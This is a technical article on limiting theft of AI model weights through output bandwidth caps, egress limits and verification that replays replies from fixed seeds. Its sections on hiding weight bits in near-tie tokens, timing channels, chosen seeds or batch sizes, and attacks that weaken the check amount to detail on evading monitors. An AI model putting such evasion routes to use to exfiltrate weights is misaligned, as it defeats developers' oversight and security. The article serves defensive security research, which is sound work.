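# Output bandwidth accounting for interfaces to protected model weights

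## What is being protected, and how leakage is counted

Output bandwidth accounting limits theft of an AI model's weights when people may use the model but not copy it. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, behind an interface. The interface answers users' requests with text, numbers or files, and the developer counts each response against a fixed budget of bits. If the budget stays well below the number of bits a thief would need to rebuild the weights, nobody can extract them through the interface, however clever the requests. The idea draws on quantitative information flow, an older branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input.

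### Weights, logits and interfaces

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled them out for protection because they contain the result of all the expensive work. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, and RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Counting bits is worth trying because the weights are so large, with frontier models already filling terabytes in 2024.

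A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where the temperature T sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. For two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 0, the first has probability 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. Sampling means picking one token at random according to these probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

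An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model to change its behaviour. In the usual low-rank form, LoRA, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix might consist of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. The adapter then has 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original matrix. Adapters matter here because people who fine-tune a model may want to export the adapter, which depends on the protected weights.

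Many researchers would rather have a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), text alone supports only limited and noisy evaluation. Output probabilities also allow model comparison and a little work on interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers), while open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, though not all. *Beyond Release* (2025) also notes that interpretability research often requires the weights. But a developer cannot recall a checkpoint after sharing it. Companies have long limited outside researchers' access because of concerns about security, privacy and intellectual property. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) accepts these concerns as valid but argues that, with newer technology, they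 no longer justify the limits. Limited access also hinders safety work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluators who get inconsistent access and have days rather than weeks for their evaluations.

RAND argues that most uses of the weights don't need flexible read access, so an interface can serve as a compromise. For a lab that wants to withstand criminal hacking groups and its own insiders, RAND suggests a text-only public service that returns tokens or logits. Trusted researchers could have richer functions for fine-tuning, or a server that runs any code they like but limits output to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

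### Two attackers

How much a thief can extract through such an interface depends heavily on what the thief controls. An outside querier can only send requests to an interface that works as designed. With a compromised server, an intruder controls the machine that holds the weights and can choose what it sends. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume both kinds of access at once. Someone outside controls the prompts, random seeds, temperature and query rate, while an accomplice inside controls every outgoing message.

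On an uncompromised server, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris". Almost any other competent model would give the same answer, so the user learns almost nothing about these particular weights. On a compromised server, an intruder can use the next few bits of the weight file to choose the words of the reply, and an accomplice who receives it can recover those bits. The reply can still look normal. Rinberg and colleagues note that steganography (hiding data in innocent-looking messages) with language models can embed almost as many bits as the response has entropy, a measure of its natural randomness.

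So the outside querier learns only what the computation reveals when it runs as designed. That can still be a lot if the developer chose the computation badly. RAND's extreme example is a function that returns a single weight by its index. This function works as designed, but enough calls to it return the entire weights file.

### The counting rule

If a user can receive any one of N distinguishable responses, one response reveals at most log₂ N bits about the weights. This rule goes back to Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). Smith asked how likely an adversary is to guess a secret in one try, and how much seeing the program's output raises that chance.

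Smith calls the probability that the adversary's best single guess is correct the vulnerability, V. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and leakage is the fall in min-entropy once the adversary has seen the output. A uniformly random 32-bit number has a vulnerability of 2⁻³² and so a min-entropy of 32 bits. A program that prints the number's last five bits has 32 possible outputs, each of which leaves 2²⁷ equally likely secrets, so it leaks 5 bits and leaves 27.

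To prove the general bound, let V be the probability that the thief's best guess is correct before any response arrives. After seeing a response y, the thief guesses the weights w that now look most likely. The chance that w are the true weights and the response is y is P(w) × P(y given w), which is at most P(w) and so at most V. There are N possible responses, so the thief's total chance of success is at most N × V, and the min-entropy falls by at most log₂ N.

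This argument does not depend on how the machine picks its response, so the bound covers both an outside querier and a compromised server. It also holds under random sampling and against a thief with unlimited computing power.

Smith proved that the leakage is exactly log₂ N when the program is deterministic and the secret uniform, and that this equals the program's channel capacity, the classical measure of the most information a channel can carry. Smith also pointed out that leakage and classical capacity can differ for randomised programs, but log₂ N is still an upper bound on the leakage. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, restates the exact formula for randomised programs, which takes the highest probability that any secret gives each response, adds these probabilities over all responses, and takes the logarithm of the sum. Each of the N probabilities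 is at most 1, so the result is at most log₂ N. Mestel also cites a theorem that the quantity this formula gives limits what an observer gains towards a partial or approximate guess. This matters for weights because a thief would accept a slightly damaged copy.

Shannon's average information is the wrong leakage measure for a developer with one valuable file to lose, because it can make a program that sometimes reveals the whole secret look safer than one that never does. Smith showed this with two programs that each take a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second 9, even though the first reveals everything one time in eight. Min-entropy, which is based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try, puts the leaks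 at about 61 and 9 bits.

The ceilings on leakage add up over multiple queries. Two calls with N₁ and N₂ possible responses have at most N₁ × N₂ possible transcripts, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This holds even if the attacker reads the first answer before choosing the second question, because that choice depends only on the answer and on things unrelated to the weights. A lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) shows that an observation with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the remaining min-entropy by at most λ bits, whatever the observer has already seen. Applying the lemma to each response gives the running total. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) shows that adaptive questioning can make an attack much shorter, but that a long enough fixed list of questions extracts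 just as much information.

Under this rule, each token in an ordinary reply from one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore carries at most about 2.1 kilobytes. Leaking a one-terabyte weight file at this rate would take about 470 billion tokens, even if every token were used to carry weight data. An interface that returned all 128,256 logits as 16-bit numbers could leak up to about two million bits for each position in the text, about 120,000 times the limit for the token alone.

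### What the count has to include

N must cover everything the recipient can tell apart. Suppose replies run from 0 to 1,000 tokens and the operator counts only the visible tokens. The length of the reply is then an uncounted signal with 1,001 possible values, which can carry up to 10 bits. Counting the marker that ends a reply as one more token fixes this. Error messages and the time at which a reply arrives must be counted too. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing channels by assumption, whereas Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* says that the account has to include them, but that a developer can probably keep them negligible. Users who pool their answers count as one recipient.

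If the server is compromised, the count must include even more possible messages. Suppose a status field is four bytes wide, but the honest software only ever writes one of four codes to it. The field can carry at most 2 bits while that software is in control, but 32 bits once an intruder takes over, unless a trusted machine downstream rejects everything except the four codes. The ceiling depends on how many different messages can get through, which the server's design documents do not determine.

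A thief needs only the information about the weights that they don't already have, so the starting figure is the min-entropy of the weights rather than the file size. A thief who has an earlier version of the model, or who accepts a less accurate copy, may need far fewer bits. RAND advises developers to assume 4 bits per weight when they set limits, and to treat a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its size in memory.

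### Ceiling and usable bits

The ceiling is the most information a response could carry. An attacker may be able to fill only part of it with information about the weights, and for an outside querier that part can be a tiny fraction. For example, a password check answers yes or no, so its ceiling is 1 bit. For a random 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the average leak at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

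Smith compares password guessing with binary search, in which each question asks whether the secret is larger than some number. Both attacks get one-bit answers, but a thousand password guesses can sort the possible secrets into only 1,001 groups, which is worth about 10 bits, while a thousand well-chosen comparisons can sort them into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups and yield the full 1,000 bits. Counting every answer at its one-bit maximum gives 1,000 bits for both attacks, which is correct for the binary search but about 100 times too high for password guessing.

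Sampling noise widens the gap. Suppose a thief wants to know which of two sets of weights is behind the interface. For a certain prompt with two possible next tokens, one set gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The formula that Mestel restates gives a leakage of log₂(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.14 bits, while the ceiling is 1 bit.

An intruder on a compromised server does not have this limitation, since they can choose the token directly. The main constraint on them is the risk of discovery. Redwood Research thinks that attackers probably cannot use most of the bits leaving a data centre, because users would notice spoiled answers. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about users and monitoring, whereas the ceiling is mathematically proven. A developer who budgets by the ceiling is safe but may have to turn away honest customers. Using an estimate of usable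 bits instead would let the developer serve more of them, but would leave the weights exposed if the estimate is wrong.

There are three views of what counting output bits can guarantee. Redwood Research would cap every bit that leaves the host, so that even a fully compromised server could not send the weights out in time. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes that this cap cannot be lower than what customers need to receive. Rinberg and colleagues would check whether the model would really have produced the outputs, so an intruder could leak data only through the small variation between honest runs. The third view is that output bits are the wrong thing to count, because a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers (distillation) without obtaining any of the weights. The three views disagree about how few bits make a usable stolen copy, how much output honest use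 requires, what each channel carries in practice, and how counting at the interface fits with a limit on the host.

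## The case for capping every bit that leaves the host

An egress limit caps how much data of any kind may leave a machine or building in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. Egress limits suit model weights because the weights are so large.

Most secrets are too small for an output cap to protect, but model weights are large enough that a cap can delay their theft. If a data centre may send out 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder can send out a 32-byte encryption key in under a third of a millisecond, but a one-terabyte weight file takes 100 days. In general, a theft takes at least S/R, where S is the amount of data the thief needs and R is the cap. Raising the cap to 100 gigabytes a day cuts the time to 10 days, or to one day if the thief needs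 only a tenth of the file.

S/R does not depend on the thief's skill, so the cap is attractive to a developer worried about a compromised server. Counting bits at the interface works only if everything leaves through the interface, and an intruder who controls the machine can open another connection. A limit on the cable covers replies, error messages, logs, remote logins and the intruder's own connection. Even if every computer behind the cable is hostile, the developer has to trust only the equipment that counts or slows the traffic, and that equipment doesn't need to understand what it carries.

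### Two data centres and a slow cable

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, developed this idea into a design in February 2024. The cap has to leave room for replies to customers, so the design depends on how much text a model sends out over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. Greenblatt expected the total for a lab's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and suggested compressing the replies to reduce it.

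In the design, an inner data centre holds the weights and generates the tokens, while an outer data centre deals with users. The outer data centre gives each request an ID and passes it inwards. The reply comes back with the same ID, and because the outer data centre already has the prompt, the inner one never needs to send it back out. The lab's own researchers, who may run the model far more than any customer, could work in an intermediate data centre next to the inner one. Limits would apply both to what they receive from the inner data centre and to what they send to the outside world. Much of their data would never need to leave the local network.

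Greenblatt would use optical splitters on the outbound cables to copy the traffic to several independent counters, some of them made by a different manufacturing process in case the usual hardware has a backdoor. The counters would have no internet connection, and staff would read them only on a display. The cables themselves would be too slow to carry the whole weight file quickly, even if all the monitoring failed.

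A single accurate counter is enough to reveal excess traffic, but someone then has to act on the reading. The slow cable limits traffic even if nobody is watching. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second and about three months over a link of 1 megabit per second.

This assumes that data can leave only through the cable. Greenblatt therefore imagines a building with thick concrete walls, one entrance, and a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Guards would search and scan people as they leave, and maintenance staff would work in groups of five who watch one another. The developer could build this before training starts, while people can still come and go freely, or could train the model elsewhere and carry the weights in by hand.

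Timing is harder to control because a byte counter would miss an intruder who signals through the gaps between messages. Greenblatt thought that preventing this might require keeping the computers at the end of the cable uncompromised, which is a much stronger requirement than having one trustworthy counter.

A slow theft also gives the developer time to change the weights while the thief is still copying them. Reordering the neurons in a transformer, the usual type of language model, doesn't change its outputs as long as the reordering is consistent across the weights. If the developer reorders them regularly, pieces copied before and after a reordering no longer fit together. The thief then has to either put the neurons into a standard order before sending each piece, which may be hard to do unnoticed, or use considerably more bandwidth.

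Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal can, at fairly low cost, make it impossible to extract the weights without defeating the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. These are the guesses of one person who disclaimed expertise in security, had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the subject, and had not had security experts review the post. The greatest uncertainty was the ratio of generated text to model size, which labs can estimate from their own records much better than outsiders.

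### From proposal to practice

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The company seems to have added these controls to its plans late. Its safety policy, introduced in Anthropic (2023), requires stronger protections for more capable models. In October 2024, the security measures it listed as planned for ASL-3 included decoy weights and a rule that several people must authorise access to the real weights, but no egress cap.

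By May 2025 Anthropic had more than 100 security controls for its weights, and it described the egress limits as more specific to protecting weights than the others. The limits slow outbound traffic, and when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. This differs from Greenblatt's slow cable because the blocking depends on detection. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being caught. To limit outbound data, the company first had to find out what was leaving its internal systems and why, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

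Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable security measures in its February 2026 risk report. It claims only that the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect. ASL-3 covers most attackers who do not work for a state, but not nation-state attackers with new exploits or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A hard cap would matter most against these excluded attackers because they are the most likely to get past other defenses. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives a figure for the limit.

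Anthropic's next report again included egress limits among ten controls, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits are among them. The company also expected weight security to become harder. It is adding computing capacity across providers whose security varies, and every new site that holds the weights adds another boundary to cap. As the company closes off other ways to access a model's abilities, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

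Isolated environments would make a cap easier to enforce, because all traffic would have to cross a few known links. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose by working on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. It now planned to run inference (the everyday use of a trained model) in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes had not focused on physical security to match the network isolation, and the company added data-centre physical security to its goals.

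### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1), contains the most detailed requirements for a cap. Security Level 5 is RAND's name for protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In May 2025, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) described the task force behind the draft as about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to make this level an option for American labs within three years. By March 2026 its technical group had grown to 100. The draft's acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not imply their endorsement.

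The standard calls for a network with no outside connections, containing still more isolated areas called weight enclaves. An enclave contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. It runs only software that the organisation has tested and signed. Each enclave stays within one building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

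The cap comes under SC-7(10), a control in a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. The control requires organisations to prevent exfiltration but doesn't prescribe one method. Thiergart and colleagues specify a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each enclave, enforced by hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects an exfiltration attempt. They add bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and monitoring for steganography as further layers. If the accounts contain an error or an intruder evades them, the weights may still be safe, because the hardware limits how fast data can leave.

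The draft's main stated assumption is that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that is false, an organisation needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues chose a case where it is more likely to be true, a lab close to fully automating AI research that gets more value from using the model internally than from selling access. The network they describe has no publicly accessible parts. Such a lab can put its data-intensive systems inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from replies, or send out only a summary of results. It can also send out a high-level plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside carry it out.

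The cap is restrictive even there, because any transfer too big for it has to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites normally requires exchanging a lot of data between them, and the draft acknowledges that the cap may make such training infeasible. A speculative workaround would be to carry the training updates between sites on physical media once a day.

Thiergart and colleagues leave developers to set the cap according to the size of the model and the threats they face, so that theft becomes infeasible within an acceptable time. If a developer wants to protect a two-terabyte model for two years and assumes that a thief needs only a tenth of the file, the cap is about 274 megabytes a day, or 25 kilobits per second. Without compression, that is enough for about 130 million tokens a day. A research group might manage with this, but OpenAI was producing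 around 100 billion words a day, according to a figure from its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Redwood Research. A large public service would have to accept a much looser cap or find ways to send much less data.

### Time to notice

Even a loose cap helps if someone is monitoring the link. Roy Rinberg, who works on checking models' outputs for stolen data, divides thefts into those that finish before anyone can respond, those that take days to weeks, and those that take months to years. In Rinberg's view, the cap should move a theft from the first group to the second. Monitoring and incident response should then stretch it to months or years, because a thief who has to stay unnoticed can use only part of the link's capacity.

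Without a cap, an alarm may be useless. If the whole file can leave in 13 minutes, detecting the theft after that is too late to prevent the loss. With a cap, the loss is at most the cap multiplied by the time it takes to notice the theft and cut the connection. At 100 gigabytes a day, a team that needs two days to do this loses at most 200 gigabytes, a fifth of a one-terabyte file. A more careful thief who uses 1% of the cap to blend in with normal traffic needs 1,000 days to take the file, and by then the model may no longer be worth stealing.

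For a service with heavy traffic, the cap alone achieves much less. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day. Stealing the weights would take at least about one day, and they estimate that checking the outputs would raise that minimum to more than 200 days.

The one-day figure is based on the thief taking over the entire link. One objection is that someone would notice if all of a company's customers got nothing for 24 hours. The thief could therefore use only the spare capacity, plus whatever they could take before the failures exposed them, so the cap should hold for longer than a day. Rinberg agrees that people would notice, but replies that this helps only while the theft is still under way. The cap is meant to slow the theft enough for people to notice before it finishes.

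The objection does show that S/R is a worst case. How much longer a real theft would take depends on the spare capacity, which operators need for busy periods. Suppose the cap is a terabyte a day and customers use 600 gigabytes on average. A thief could take the other 400 gigabytes each day and have a one-terabyte file in two and a half days. No requests would fail, so customers would have no reason to complain, and the developer would have to spot the extra traffic itself. To take more than the spare capacity, the thief would have to displace real replies or hide data inside them, and doing either on a large scale for long would risk detection.

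### Physical theft and misuse in place

An egress limit on a cable does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. Greenblatt lists drilling through the walls, smuggling storage devices out with staff, and hiding a small robot in the building during construction that later drills its way out. Forcing thieves to use such methods would still be a considerable gain, because they would need people or equipment on site, unlike a remote attacker. Rinberg suggests that a cap might help even if a hostile state seized the data centre. Combined with enclosures that destroy the chips when opened, it could give the owner time to retake the site. Rinberg calls this speculative and probably wrong in some way, because a state might get past the enclosures, and an owner who lost the weights would be unlikely to get them back.

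The cap is also much less help against an intruder who uses the model without taking the weights. Because text is much smaller than weights, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, under which copying out a one-terabyte file takes 100 days, still lets out nearly five billion tokens a day. An intruder could put a small part of that to harmful use without the developer's monitoring. Greenblatt considered this much less bad than losing the weights, since the developer may eventually discover the intruder and shut them out, but still a potentially huge problem.

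The same goes for anything else small enough to fit under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and Greenblatt expected that an intruder could probably take a lab's internal code. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that compressing the weights can shorten a theft by several orders of magnitude, so a cap based on the full file size could be far too high.

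## The case for checking which outputs the model would really have produced

A cap on bytes gives little protection when a service sends out as many bytes of text in a day as the model's weights contain, because the developer has to assume that an intruder chose every byte. But on an honest server, the model, the prompt and a set of random numbers determine nearly all of the text. Rinberg and colleagues therefore have a trusted machine compute the reply the model should have given. The developer then counts only the bits that an intruder controlling the server could have chosen without failing the check.

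### Why plausible text is not enough

An earlier proposal checked only whether the outgoing text was plausible. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested running a small language model over everything that leaves the data centre and measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly the small model predicts the text. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish, so the filter would block them. The developer could even let through, say, 100 megabytes a day of text that fails the filter, because at that rate the two terabytes that Karvonen gave as the size of GPT-4 would take 20,000 days to leave.

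A commenter objected that an intruder can hide data in natural text. If a model gives "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each, either word reads well, and choosing between them sends one bit. A reply with a hundred such places can carry 100 bits at normal perplexity. The commenter added that compressing the replies is always better than filtering them, since a small model can also compress any text it can predict, and a hard limit can then apply to the compressed file. Karvonen answered that the filter would still reduce how much an intruder could hide in each token, especially if the intruder controlled only some of the machines, but had no figures for the reduction.

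The filter cannot determine which of many natural replies the server should have sent. Nobody can under ordinary random sampling, because the random numbers are not visible outside the server. The developer can change this by fixing those numbers in advance.

### Replaying a reply from a fixed seed

Software usually gets its random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Many inference servers, including the open-source program vLLM, use these numbers to pick tokens by the Gumbel-Max method. The seed supplies a noise value gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and the server picks the token with the highest value of

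ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution because each token then wins exactly as often as its ordinary sampling probability requires. With logits of 2 and 0 at T = 1, the first token wins 88% of the time over many seeds. For any single seed, however, the winner is already settled.

The check by Rinberg and colleagues uses this in four steps:

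1. A trusted random number generator fixes the seed for a request, so that the inference server cannot choose it.
2. The inference server writes the reply. A separate machine, which passes the reply to the user, logs the prompt, the reply, the seed and the versions of the model and code.
3. A trusted verification server picks logged replies at random and runs each one, together with its prompt, through its own copy of the model.
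4. The verification server recreates the noise from the seed, finds the winning token at each position and compares it with the token that the user received.

The verifier takes the logged reply as given and computes which token should have come next at each position. It doesn't generate a new reply for comparison, because the two texts would diverge after the first different word. A single pass through the model covers all positions at once, so checking a token costs several times less than generating it. The developer can also check just a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The intruder must not be able to predict which replies will be sampled, or they could hide the stolen data in the others.

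If both machines did exactly the same arithmetic, only one token would be acceptable at each position. The server would then have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice, and it could not send a hidden message without visibly deviating from those tokens.

### Near-ties

The arithmetic is not exactly the same, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling together. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's replies significantly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism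 in LLM Inference* reports that commercial interfaces give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

These small errors matter only when two tokens almost tie. Suppose "large" has a logit of 2.000 and noise of 0.350, for a total of 2.350, while "big" has a logit of 1.400 and noise of 0.948, for a total of 2.348. The verifier computes "large" as the output. But if rounding on the server raises the logit of "big" by 0.003, an honest server picks "big". The verifier therefore has to accept both words, and an intruder can send one bit by choosing between them. If the noise for "big" were only 0.100, its total would be 1.500, and ordinary rounding could not make up the difference of 0.850, so an intruder who sent "big" would leave evidence.

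In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this gap as a score called Token-DiFR, which is the highest total at a position minus the total of the token actually sent. The score is zero when the two tokens match and grows as the mismatch becomes harder to explain by rounding. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and mismatches usually involved only two or three candidates.

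The slack varies between services. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own server, where they controlled the load and the hardware, the figure was 99.8%.

### How much a thief could still send

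Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game between two thieves and a warden. One thief controls the inference server and the other receives replies outside, and they may agree on any plan beforehand. The inside thief gets n random bits, which stand for weights the outside thief doesn't know, and writes a reply. If the warden flags it, the thieves lose. Otherwise, they win if the outside thief names all n bits. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A good warden keeps the thieves' chance of winning close to that while rarely flagging honest replies.

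Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits for this game. The most general one holds even if both thieves know the seed. If K different replies would pass the check, the thieves can send at most log₂ K bits, which is the counting rule applied to acceptable replies instead of possible ones. For example, if a 500-token reply has two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one at each of the rest, there are 2¹⁰ acceptable replies. The limit is then 10 bits, compared with about 8,600 bits if the server could send any token. They expect that a skilled attacker could get close to the log₂ K limit.

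The other two limits assume that the outside thief does not know the seed, and that the seed is too long for the reply to reveal. They also simplify the slack by assuming that each position independently has a small chance, about 2% in the experiments, of offering two acceptable tokens. One of the limits requires that the noise for each token depends on the tokens before it, and that the inside thief has no time to try out many versions of a reply. The developer could enforce the second condition by setting a minimum speed for replies. If both conditions hold, the thieves can send little more than 0.02 bits per token.

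The remaining limit assumes a trusted machine that releases the noise for the next token only after the server has committed to the previous one. It should be the tightest of the three, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same 2%. The formula seems to count every position with only one acceptable token as a transmission error, but with two possible symbols, that token would match the one the thief wanted half the time. Correcting this gives a limit of about 0.0003 bits per token.

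The check works only if the log is complete and impossible to alter, the verification server is trustworthy, and nothing leaks through timing. That server also holds the weights, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so its own traffic can be capped very low with little disruption. The paper's threat model lets outsiders choose seeds, but an appendix forbids it. The appendix has to be right, because an intruder who can pick among 1,024 seeds can send up to 10 bits per reply without a single mismatch.

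### The measured result

For their experiments, Rinberg and colleagues generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user prompts. They used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger being Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their check sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices before the noise is added, and dangerous if it is not. With a cutoff at the top eight, they count a suspicious token as log₂ 8 = 3 bits and a dangerous one as the full 17 or so. A safe token counts as log₂ of the number of tokens that would have been safe in its place, usually zero bits.

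On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the charges came to about 0.086 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. By the paper's estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract says the rate is below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, while the list of contributions says 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A million honest tokens would produce 10,000 false flags at the higher rate and 100 at the lower. No table shows which is correct, but the charts give the rate in percent, which favours the lower figure. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also read it as 0.01% in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

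The 200 days depend on how much text the service sends. Cankaya and colleagues, who were designing equipment to monitor data centres under an international agreement, applied a rounded figure of 0.1 bits per token to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If the cluster ran at full load and an intruder controlled every reply, the intruder could extract a terabyte in less than three days. This case is extreme, but it shows that the check slows theft by a fixed factor and does not guarantee any particular number of days.

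The slowdown factor also depends on the prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that it fell to between 60 and 118, depending on the model, when an outside accomplice sent prompts designed to weaken the check.

### Removing the slack

Since the remaining channel comes from rounding differences, a verifier that could reproduce the rounding would close most of it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the rounding seems random mostly because information about the run is missing. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order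 they finish. A server would have to record only one extra number at each step, the batch size, because the other settings rarely change.

The verifier wouldn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs through a complete pass of a model with 4 billion parameters. With exact replay, any mismatch would prove that something was wrong. However, an intruder who controls the batch size could still choose a size that resolves a near-tie the way they want, so a trusted machine would have to set or check the batch size.

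Developers could instead make the server's results independent of the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of routines that does this, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal performance loss for the ones it built for its V4 models. *LLM-42* describes a third method, which keeps the fast routines and uses scheduling to make the results repeatable. Until one of these methods is in general use, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches.

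### Why the evidence has to build up over many replies

One mismatched token is very weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR mainly to catch companies that serve a cheaper version of a model than they advertise, and more than 95% of the tokens often matched even when the model had been swapped this way. They needed about 300 tokens to recognise a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, and between 1,000 and 5,000 for subtler changes. When they pooled honest results from two types of GPU, their standard score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens, though a few thousand were enough on matching hardware. The verifier also has to run the same version of the model as the server. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR wrongly flagged honest 4-bit models when the reference copy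 used full precision.

A patient attacker can make each mismatch look innocent and still cause more of them than honest traffic would. Raising an alarm at the first odd token doesn't solve this, because honest traffic contains odd tokens too. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, 250 honest replies of 500 tokens would produce about a dozen false flags. Testing the running total after every reply has a similar flaw, because a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time will eventually raise one if it is repeated often enough.

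Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a test in October 2026 that can run indefinitely. It works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each reply, stakes part of it on the reply containing a mismatch where the two leading tokens were far apart. After each reply the money is multiplied by

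1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if such a mismatch occurred and 0 if not, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets the size of the stake.

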